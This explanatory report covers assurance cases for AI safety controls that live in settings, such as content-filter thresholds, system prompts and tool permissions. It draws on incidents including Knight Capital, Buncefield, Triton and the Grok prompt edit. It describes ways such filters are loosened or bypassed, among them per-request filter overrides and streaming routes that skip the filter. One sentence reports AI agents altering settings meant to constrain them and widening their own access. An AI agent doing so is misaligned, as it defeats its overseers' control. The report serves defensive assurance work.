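# Assurance cases for configuration-based safety controls that can be removed or altered after deployment

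## What are configuration-based safety controls and assurance cases?

A configuration-based safety control is a safeguard whose effect depends on settings, rules, prompts or data that someone can change without rebuilding the system. For example, a chatbot's content filter may score each reply for violence or hate and block it if the score crosses a threshold set in a settings page or configuration file. If an administrator loosens the threshold, the same software lets through replies it would previously have blocked.

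An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Nuclear operators, railways and defence contractors have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to do so too. Safety cases become difficult when they rely on safeguards that someone can edit after approval.

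Other types of safeguard are harder to undo. Removing a pressure relief valve requires tools and leaves a gap that an inspector can see. To remove a check in program code, a developer has to edit the source, rebuild the program and install the result. A language model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and changing them takes more training. Each of these changes produces a new object, such as a new build or weights file, and organisations generally have some procedure for approving new objects, whereas editing a setting leaves the existing object unchanged.

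The distinction between a system's configuration and its built-in behaviour is less clear for AI models than for hardware such as valves. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a large model's behaviour can change qualitatively with its prompting configuration as well as with further training. An instruction in a configuration file can therefore weaken a refusal learned in training.

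### The main kinds

The simplest configuration-based safety control in an AI system is the system prompt, text that the company running the application places before the user's messages to instruct the model, for example, not to give dosage advice or discuss other customers' orders. Deleting an instruction from the prompt removes that control. Because the prompt only steers the model, even an intact prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

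Input and output filters instead rely on a separate classifier, usually a small model, that gives each message a score *s*. The filter blocks the message when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for business customers of Google's Gemini models, describes such filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. Raising *t* from "medium" to "high" lets every message with a medium score through. The classifier is still as accurate as when it was tested, so a report on the classifier alone cannot show whether the control still works.

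These two kinds often appear together. In Google Cloud's code samples, the system prompt ("Be as mean as possible") and the filter thresholds are a few lines apart in one request to the model. A programmer with access to the code can change both.

Tool permissions list the actions open to an agent, which is a model that acts through other software, for example by reading mail or placing orders. Adding one line to the list can turn an agent that drafts payments into one that makes them. Rate limits cap how many requests or actions the system accepts in a given time. They slow down an attacker who tries thousands of phrasings and limit the damage from an agent that has gone wrong. An account-level exemption, which a service provider records against a customer's account, lifts a control for that customer or allows the customer to lift it. It may not appear anywhere in the customer's own files.

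Other branches of engineering have used configuration-based safety controls for much longer. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen falls below a limit, and a nurse can lower the limit to quiet a monitor that keeps going off. Calibration data are a less obvious example because they aren't labeled as safety settings. Suppose a gas detector multiplies its raw sensor signal by a stored constant to get a concentration, and sounds an alarm at a reading of 20. If a technician loads a constant half the correct size, the alarm sounds only at a true concentration of 40, even though the alarm limit is still 20 and the electronics work correctly.

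### Adjustable filters in two commercial services

Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and others through a cloud service named Foundry. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the service sorts prompts and replies into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) for each of four kinds of harm. Google's *Safety settings* describes filters for developers who use Gemini models directly. These filters rate how likely content is to be unsafe, rather than how severe the harm is, and are off unless the developer turns them on.

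| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable harm categories | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, jailbreak attempts |
| Current default | Blocks medium and high severity, in prompts and replies | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later models |
| Who may loosen a threshold | Any customer | Any developer |
| Who may switch a filter off | Customers with Microsoft's approval | Any developer |

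The approval that Microsoft requires is an account-level exemption of the kind described above. Customers need it to turn off the four harm filters, partly or entirely, or to use "annotate only" mode, in which the service labels harmful content but lets it through. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft currently admits no new ones. Without approval, any customer may set the filters to stop only high-severity content, or switch off the separate shield against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions), which is on by default. A second shield, against malicious instructions hidden in documents that the model reads, is off until a customer enables it.

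These controls are easy to change. Microsoft allows only people with an owner's role on the account to edit guardrails, its newer name for named sets of these controls, and a newly assigned guardrail takes effect immediately. Some controls, such as the violence filter on user input, cannot be deleted, but an editor can override them with a different setting. A program can also name a filter in the header of a single request, and for that request the named filter replaces the one on the deployment, the customer's running copy of the model. An administrator who looks at the deployment's settings may then see the approved filter while the application is using another. If the header names a filter that does not exist, the service returns an error and the request stops, which engineers call failing closed.

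An agent in Foundry inherits the guardrail of its underlying model until someone assigns the agent its own. Microsoft warns that the agent's guardrail then fully overrides the model's. If the new guardrail has no control for tool calls, the service does not scan what the agent sends to its tools. A guardrail can also include a control that has no effect. For example, a customer can assign an agent a guardrail that checks whether replies are faithful to their source documents, but that check does not work on agents yet.

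Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for developers on Google's app-building platform, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as harms against which protections are always active. These protections are effectively built in for customers, who cannot change them, but Google's own engineers may be able to. Whether a control counts as configuration-based can therefore depend on whose access is being considered.

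A threshold's name is also a poor description of what it does. On Google Cloud, "block medium and above" considers both the probability and the severity of harm when set through the programming interface with the default method, but only probability when set in the web console. The manuals are unreliable too. One Google Cloud page gives "off" as the default for recent models, then labels the medium threshold as the default further down. Someone who needs to know what settings a system was running has to obtain the actual values.

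### The parts of an assurance case

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, maintains the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, one of the two common ways of writing assurance cases. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a convincing argument, reasoned and backed by evidence, that something such as a system or service will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The quoted phrase matters for configuration-based controls because a system's settings help define its application.

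A claim is a statement that is either true or false and needs support. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from Adelard, the British consultancy that devised the other common notation, includes "Unit testing is complete" and "Design personnel are suitably qualified" among its examples. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as a test report or a design document. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and a case needs one because evidence rarely proves the claim by itself. For example, a test report covers only the prompts that somebody tried, so the argument has to show why the results support a claim about the prompts that customers will send.

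Both notations draw the case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses the plain words. An invented case about an online shop's chat assistant could run like this in either:

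- Claim (GSN: goal): the assistant withholds at least 99 in 100 violent replies.
- Argument (GSN: strategy): every reply passes through an output filter, and the filter catches at least that share.
- Evidence (GSN: solution): a report on 5,000 test prompts.
- Context: this model version, the shop's customers, violence threshold at medium.

Context specifies what the claim is about. GSN has a separate symbol for context, while Adelard lets authors write it into the claim. GSN also has symbols for a justification, which explains why the author considers a step acceptable, and for an assumption, which is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. The shop's case contains an unwritten assumption that the threshold will stay at medium.

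A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. For the shop, one defeater would be "the application's code names a weaker filter in its request headers". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, compare a defeater for an argument to a hazard for a system. They recommend that people building a case look for defeaters, because they tend to notice whatever confirms the case. In their method, a reader can enter even an uneasy feeling in the diagram as a doubt. While the doubt is open, the part of the case it points to and everything above that part, up to the main claim, count as unsupported.

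If the shop searches its code and finds no such header, it has refuted the defeater, and the record of the search stays in the case for the next reader who has the same worry. If it finds the header, it has confirmed the defeater and must change the case, and perhaps the system. Bloomfield and colleagues allow one exception, for a flaw small enough that whoever writes the case can openly accept it as a residual risk. The current version of GSN has a similar notation, with a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross over any element that a challenge has defeated.

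SCSC states that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. The diagram is useful because it lets a reader see where to object.

### From reactor fires to AI models

Several British industries adopted safety cases in response to accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. In each case, the idea was that the regulator should set the goal and let the company, which knows its own plant, show how it meets that goal, because prescriptive rules tend to lag behind industries that change fast.

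The review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. Habli and colleagues concede that critics have a point about the lack of robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Industries adopt them largely because the approach looks sensible.

Security engineers have borrowed assurance cases from safety engineering. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, notes that the car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, now requires them, and that "acceptably secure" has no meaning until the case states its target level of security. The case for a control that a person can edit needs to draw on both fields, because a threshold may be wrong through an engineer's mistake, which safety engineering usually addresses,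 or because someone deliberately changed it to defeat the control, which security engineering usually addresses.

Developers of the most capable AI models have started using safety cases in the past few years. Google DeepMind has written one arguing that a model lacks the ability to scheme, or work covertly against its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares that safety case with the engineering records that accompany safety cases in older industries. It points out that without a definition of the system, it is unclear what the case covers. This applies to every system with adjustable settings.

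### Provider, operator and reviewer

Such a case involves a provider that supplies the system, an operator that runs it, and a reviewer that judges the assurance case. For the shop, Microsoft might be the provider and the shop the operator. The reviewer could be a regulator, an outside auditor or the shop's own safety committee. One organisation can hold two of the roles, as when a developer runs its own model as a public chatbot.

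The parties control different settings. The provider chooses the defaults, grants exemptions and decides when to replace one model version with another. The operator writes the system prompt, sets thresholds within the range the provider permits, and grants tool permissions. The reviewer usually edits nothing and may see only what the other two share. Lee and colleagues point out a problem for operators whose applications depend on another company's model. The provider may update the model without notice, so the operator cannot promise to keep the approved configuration unchanged.

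### Approved baseline and drift

Suppose the shop ran its 5,000 test prompts in January with the violence threshold at medium, and the reviewer accepted the case. The exact recorded versions and settings behind that decision are the approved baseline. In March an engineer moves the threshold to high because the filter keeps blocking descriptions of crime novels. The difference between the approved baseline and the running system is called drift, whether or not anyone intended it. January's report is still accurate about the system tested then, but it is no evidence about the system customers are using in March.

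Let *c*₀ be the approved settings and *cₜ* the settings on day *t*. The tests support a statement about *c*₀, but the main claim concerns *cₜ* on every day that the case covers. The case must therefore also claim that *cₜ* is the same as *c*₀ or that the difference does no harm, and tests on *c*₀ cannot establish either. This is true even when the change makes a filter stricter. A threshold of low would stop more violent replies, but it might also stop the assistant from warning a customer about a sharp blade, which the January tests did not cover. Microsoft accordingly advises customers to repeat their measurements whenever they update a guardrail.

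Recording a baseline is more work than noting a threshold, because the shop's baseline would have to include the model version, the full text of the system prompt, the threshold in each category, the tool permissions, the rate limits, any exemption on the account and any filter that the code names in its requests. Google Cloud promises not to update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, so recording the model version also identifies the filter version.

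The record should also include settings left at their defaults. An earlier version of Google's documentation gave "block some" as the default for every category, which blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm. The default for Gemini 2.5 and later is off. Google's reason is that the newer models are safe enough on their own for most uses. That may well be right, but it effectively moves the protection from the filter to the weights. An operator who relied on the old default without recording it, and then moved to a newer model, would have lost the filter without changing a safety setting, and a list of the operator's own edits would show only the new model name.

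Recent writing on AI safety cases recommends planning for change from the start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for attention to a system's capabilities throughout its life. The review of Google DeepMind's case more specifically recommends that a case for a system in service state its validity boundaries, the conditions under which it ceases to hold, in terms of model version, deployment context and capability. It also recommends re-evaluation triggers, which are events such as a model update that require the parties to re-examine the case. The shop could include its threshold in both the validity boundaries and the triggers. Someone would still have to tell the reviewer about the engineer's edit in March, or have a way of detecting it.

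## How do safety settings get removed or altered in practice?

The engineer who changed the shop's violence threshold in March had permission and meant no harm. Other changes to safety settings come from people who know they are breaking a rule, and a few come from intruders. Sorting changes by who makes them and whether they have permission is useful because a measure that prevents one kind often does nothing about another. For example, a password keeps out intruders but doesn't stop an engineer who has it.

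Most of the well-documented cases come from outside AI, because accident investigators and regulators publish long reports on explosions, crashes and market failures. In some of these cases, the safeguard included hardware or program code as well as a setting. The reports are still useful for configuration-based controls because they describe who changed what and why nobody noticed.

### Authorised changes with unforeseen effects

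Knight Capital was an American broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router filled each customer order, or "parent" order, by sending one or more "child" orders to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). After that, Power Peg would run without a working limit if anything started it, though nothing did for seven years.

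In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace an older function, Power Peg, and reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly left the new code off one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. On the morning of 1 August, the flag therefore started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

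The eighth server responded to 212 customer orders by continuously sending child orders. In about 45 minutes it made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

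Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The screen managers used to monitor the firm's positions did not display limits, so they had to know the figures already. A reviewer who asked for the account's limit would have received the correct number without learning whether it had any effect. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying these findings.

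The change at the security company CrowdStrike was closer to a pure configuration change. CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Besides new versions of the program, the company sends out data files that affect what the sensor looks for. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls the file a content configuration update, released "as part of regular operations".

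According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), several faults had to coincide to cause the crash. The tool that validated new files accepted rules that examined 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Because of an undetected error in the sensor's program, a rule that needed the 21st value made the sensor read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike had no test for a rule that required a specific 21st value rather than a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor's program was the same the day before the crash, and earlier tests of it did not show how it would behave with the new file.

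*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the CrowdStrike failure crashed 8.5 million systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. It took ten days for about 99% of the sensors to come back online. The paper cites CrowdStrike and Knight as counterexamples to a premise in Google DeepMind's safety case that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. At both companies, a single change that passed ordinary controls was enough to cause such harm, and nobody had to conceal anything.

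Knight's router failed open and kept trading without its limit. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed the whole computer, which resembles failing closed, although the crash was unplanned and was itself the harm.

### A maintenance override that nobody restored

Many safety devices let staff switch them off or simulate an alarm for testing. Someone may then finish the test and leave the device in the wrong state. This happened at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, which exploded on 11 December 2005.

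*Buncefield*, published after the criminal trial by the COMAH Competent Authority (Britain's two major-hazard regulators), explains how a safety switch on a petrol tank became useless. The tank had two protections against overfilling. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and set off alarms as the tank filled. An independent switch, set above those alarm levels, was supposed to close the valves and sound a final alarm whatever the gauge showed.

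The switch had a lever for testing. With the lever horizontal, the switch worked normally. Raising the lever triggered the alarm circuit, as a full tank would, and lowering it disabled the switch. The low position had no purpose on this tank and existed only because other customers could install the same model to detect low fuel levels. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal between tests. The contractor that installed the switch apparently took the padlock for an anti-tampering device and left it off, and the manufacturer had not explained what it was for. After periodic tests, staff left the lever either in the disabled position or free to drop into it.

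The depot had fitted this switch on 1 July 2004, more than 17 months before the explosion. Tests during that time offered little protection, because the switch could pass a test and still be left disabled afterwards.

The gauge stuck at 3:05 on the morning of the explosion. Its alarms used the same reading, so none sounded. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the tank's roof, and the switch did nothing. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, shortly after 6:01. The blast injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. In 2010 a court ordered five companies to pay about £4.35 million in fines and £4.08 million in costs. The manufacturer has since added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

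The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The regulators also criticised the depot's audits, which established that a safety management system existed but did not check whether anyone used it.

Everyone in the depot's control room could also change any parameter of the gauge system, including the alarm levels, though the regulators found no sign that this contributed to the explosion. The European Commission Joint Research Centre describes a function that could compare a tank's expected movement with its actual level and raise an alarm if they disagreed. Staff had apparently not set it up correctly for this tank on the night of the explosion.

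Someone might put an AI filter in annotate-only mode while tracking down a fault and then forget to turn blocking back on.

### An integrator that switches off a supplier's control

An integrator, which builds a product from other companies' parts, may find that a supplier's safeguard gets in the way. In 2018 Uber was testing its own automated driving system in modified Volvo SUVs. Volvo had equipped the cars with a system that could detect pedestrians, warn the driver of a collision, and brake automatically if the driver did not react.

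On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's developmental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo's own warning and braking systems were off. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that these systems switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving and came back on when a person took over.

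Both companies knew about this. Volvo had enabled Uber to build the car that way, and both companies gave technical reasons for doing so. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent braking commands at once.

Uber's own system did not fully replace the functions Uber had switched off. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to verify the hazard or let the human operator take over, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits after that delay, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator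 in Tempe was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. With Volvo's braking system active, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. These results probably overstate how well the system would have worked, because they come from its manufacturer and assume ideal sensors. The car was also going nearly 44 mph a second and a half before impact, slightly above the 43 mph limit for Volvo's pedestrian braking. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without replacing all of its capabilities, and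 that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Uber had resolved the technical conflict by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and both systems stayed active.

A supplier's evidence for a safeguard does not apply while an integrator has that safeguard switched off. Volvo's automatic braking system was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, so even excellent test results for it would have been irrelevant to the car during that time. Similarly, Microsoft's agent guardrails replace the underlying model's guardrail when a customer assigns them, so evidence for the model's guardrail may not apply to the agent. Contracts often determine whether an integrator may switch off a supplier's safeguard, including for AI models supplied to armed forces.

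### Owners who remove a control that costs them money

Some controls protect other people at the owner's expense. The emission controls on a diesel pickup truck, for example, include filters and catalysts in the exhaust system and software in the engine's computer. Maintaining them takes money and time, and removing them can improve power or fuel economy. Owners and repair shops remove these controls after the manufacturer has built and certified them, whereas Volkswagen installed its test-detecting software itself.

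*Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, estimates that emissions controls were removed from more than 550,000 trucks in about a decade. That is about 15% of the diesel trucks in their class that left the factory with controls. Investigators used sales records from 26 companies to count "delete tunes", software files that let a truck run without its controls. They counted each tune as one truck because sellers usually lock a tune to a single vehicle's identification number. The agency expects these trucks to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, as much as adding 9 million compliant trucks to the road.

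The agency warns that the count is not a national estimate of tampering. It covers only cases the agency had investigated, and only trucks whose owners completely removed or disabled the controls, so the true total may be considerably higher. Unused tunes would lower it somewhat.

Delete tunes also suppress the "check engine" light and the fault codes that would otherwise indicate missing parts, so an inspector who relied on the truck's own diagnostics would find nothing wrong. Emissions controls can also be weakened without removing any hardware. In tests for the EPA, recalibrating the engine tripled emissions of nitrogen oxides with the filters and catalysts still in place. This case is the most similar to loosening the threshold on an AI filter, because all the parts remain and only the settings have changed.

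The tampering is illegal under the Clean Air Act, and in 2020 an individual faced a civil penalty of up to $4,819 for each violation. Guillén (2026), in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*, reported that the US Justice Department had halted all criminal investigations and prosecutions over defeat devices, although civil cases could continue. Prosecutors had obtained several of the pending indictments only in 2025, according to CBS News. An assurance case that relies on the threat of prosecution to deter owners from tampering therefore depends on a policy that can change while the product is still in use.

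### Insiders, intruders and AI agents

In the cases so far, the person making the change was either doing their job or altering a machine they owned or serviced. An insider who acts without approval has legitimate access but uses it in a way the organisation has forbidden.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered its system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's replies that week included controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement released on 15 May and printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI had reversed the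 change by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

It was the second such episode in about three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February 2025 Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that on a rogue employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. The company's brief account is the only source on the May change. The remedies it announced included extra checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt, which suggests that someone inside the company made the change.

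xAI already had a rule that prompt changes must go through review, and the May edit took effect without it. The rule described what employees were supposed to do, and at least one person was able to do something else. The company also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on changes. Publication only helps an outsider to spot an unauthorised edit if the published text is the text that is running.

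Intruders, who start with neither permission nor access, can also alter safety settings. In 2017 attackers installed malware, now called Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. An indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal.

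The plant escaped harm because the malware had bugs, and the controllers detected an anomaly and failed closed, shutting the plant down. According to the FBI, the attackers used the malware in June and again in August. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) links the malware's discovery to the August shutdown, when a check on the controller's code failed and the plant opened an investigation. If both dates are right, the attackers had been inside the safety system for about two months. After the August attack, they got back into one of the plant's file servers to find out how the plant had responded.

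The attacked controller has a physical key switch on its front panel, with one position for running and another for making changes. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* cites a report by the security company Dragos that the key was in the "program" position during the attack. The manufacturer advises never leaving it there except when configuring the controller. So the attackers apparently benefited from an override that someone had left in place, much as at Buncefield. The FBI now recommends regular audits of the physical keys and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a switch is in program mode.

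AI agents have also changed settings meant to constrain them, according to OpenAI's account of events in July 2026. Such an agent doesn't fully fit either category. Someone granted it the permissions it needs for its work, and the computer may accept its edit as valid even though no person approved the change. If the agent can edit its own list of permitted tools, it can also widen its own access.

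### How far the cases fit a common pattern

Of these cases, the seven with a detailed record only partly support the view that hardly anyone breaks a safety control and that people with access remove most controls through legitimate actions.

| Case | Who made the change | With permission? | Did the control itself still work? | What exposed the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | The firm's own technical staff | Yes | Orders from one server bypassed it | Runaway trading |
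| CrowdStrike | The supplier | Yes | No, it crashed | Computers crashing |
| Buncefield | Maintenance staff | Yes, for testing | Only with the lever horizontal | The explosion |
| Uber and Volvo | The integrator, with the supplier's help | Yes | Yes, when switched on | Nothing, as both companies knew |
| Diesel trucks | Owners and repair shops | No | No, in the trucks counted | Government investigations |
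| Grok | Probably an employee | No | The bot followed the edited prompt | Strange public replies |
| Triton | Outside attackers | No | No, the malware altered it | Bugs in the malware |

People had permission in four of the seven cases, a slim majority. The claim about breaking the control has less support, since in three cases the control crashed or someone dismantled or corrupted it. Counting affected systems instead of cases gives a different result again, because the diesel trucks alone account for more than half a million deliberate and illegal removals.

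In six of the seven cases, whoever made the change already had access to the setting or the equipment through their job or because they owned it. The exception is Triton, where outsiders made the change, although someone with legitimate access had apparently left the key in the wrong position. An assurance case that concentrates on keeping strangers out would therefore have addressed only Triton.

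These cases are not a random sample, so their proportions don't show how often each route occurs. When an engineer loosens a filter and nothing bad happens, there is usually no public record. Authorised changes and forgotten overrides are probably more common than the table suggests, because most do no visible harm and break no law that would prompt an investigation.

As the last column of the table shows, none of these changes was discovered through a routine comparison of the running system with its approved baseline. Several of the lost controls were backups, which matter only when something else has already failed. The switch at Buncefield was needed once the gauge stuck, and Volvo's braking was needed once both Uber's software and the operator had missed the pedestrian. Until then, a system looks the same with or without its backup. The Buncefield depot could fill the tank for months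 with the switch disabled, and each uneventful delivery would have seemed to confirm that its protections were working.

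## What must an assurance case show for a control to count as persistent?

A control is persistent if it stays in force, as evaluated, for the whole period the assurance case covers. The case must separately address each way the control could stop working after approval, because neither tests before approval nor months of uneventful operation can establish persistence.

Suppose the online shop leaves Microsoft's service and runs a language model in its own cloud account, using software from a provider. A program called a gateway sits between the model and the customers. A classifier gives each of the model's replies a violence score *s* between 0 and 1, and the gateway withholds the reply if *s* reaches the threshold *t*. The gateway reads *t* from a policy file when it starts. The gateway, classifier and policy file make up the output filter. The shop tested the filter in January with *t*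 = 0.5, and an outside auditor accepted the assurance case.

### The claim in full

For any such control, the top claim is that control K works as evaluated in deployment D throughout period T, except after changes made under procedure P. For the shop, K is the filter, which withholds at least 99 in 100 violent replies. D is the assistant running one particular model version in the shop's cloud account and answering the shop's customers. T is the twelve months after approval. P requires the shop to repeat its tests before a change takes effect and to get approval from someone other than the person who requested the change.

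Seven smaller claims support the top claim:

1. The approved baseline identifies everything that affects the filter.
2. The running system matches that baseline.
3. Every reply to a customer passes through the filter.
4. Only authorised people and programs can change the filter.
5. Someone notices any other change within a stated time.
6. The system then responds safely.
7. Procedure P cannot itself approve an unsafe removal.

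If the baseline is complete, the running system matches it, and every reply passes through the filter, January's test results apply to the replies customers see today. Restricting access makes unapproved changes less likely, while detection and a safe response limit the damage from those that happen anyway. The claim about P is necessary because the top claim allows every change made under P. If P approved every change, the top claim would remain true even after the shop deleted the filter.

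### Identifying the baseline and matching it to what runs

The evidence for a complete baseline is a list of components, each with a version number or hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different hash. The shop's list would now also have to include the classifier, the gateway and the policy file.

The main reason to doubt such a list is that it may omit a setting that affects the filter. For example, the gateway might let an environment variable (a value that the cloud account passes to a program at start-up) override the policy file. The file would keep its approved hash while the gateway used a threshold of 0.9. To look for missing settings, the shop could build a second copy of the system in an empty cloud account, using only the list, and repeat the tests. Different results would show that the list is incomplete, but identical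 results would be weaker evidence that it is complete, since an unlisted setting might happen to have the same value in both accounts.

An assurance case can easily draw the boundary of the system too tightly. Google DeepMind's case did not define its system, so *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* presents its own model of it, with eleven components, including prompt assembly, memory, access control, safety monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's evaluations had tested only one of the eleven, the language model. The shop would make a similar mistake if its baseline covered only the classifier and the threshold.

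To show that the running system matches the baseline, the shop can regularly compare the baseline with the values in use on every copy of the gateway. Checking the policy file alone is not enough, because the gateway reads it only at start-up. An engineer could edit the file, restart the gateway and then restore the approved file, leaving the wrong threshold in memory. The shop must check every copy because one can differ from the rest, as at Knight Capital, where only one of eight servers had the wrong code. Someone may also have altered the software that reports the values. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of what it loaded, reduces the need to trust that software.

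Security certification already limits test results to a particular configuration. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards. Each evaluation refers to a "security target", a document that specifies the product and its security claims. According to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate applies only to the versions and configurations in the security target, so a certificate for version 1.0 does not cover version 1.0.1.

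Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) also treats a product as changed when the same version runs on a different hardware or software platform. If the provider evaluated the filter in its own laboratory, the shop would have to argue that moving it to the shop's cloud made no difference.

### The reference monitor

The claims that every reply passes through the filter and that only authorised parties can change it derive from military research in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried mainly about a malicious user with legitimate access who writes a program to modify or bypass the computer's controls.

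The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

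- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

Under the second requirement, any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If the mechanism were too large, nobody could establish that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction suspended. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

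The shop's filter does a similar job for replies. As evidence that the filter is always invoked, the shop could show that its network rules let only the gateway connect to the model, and that the classifier scores as many replies each day as the model produces. A second route to the customer would defeat this claim. Suppose the shop adds a faster mode that displays each word as the model writes it, while the classifier scores the whole reply at the end. The two counts would still match, but customers would have read the violent replies before the filter could withhold them. Anderson's point about exemptions also applies here. If staff have a debugging tool that shows unfiltered replies, and customers could see its output, the tool needs as much scrutiny as the filter.

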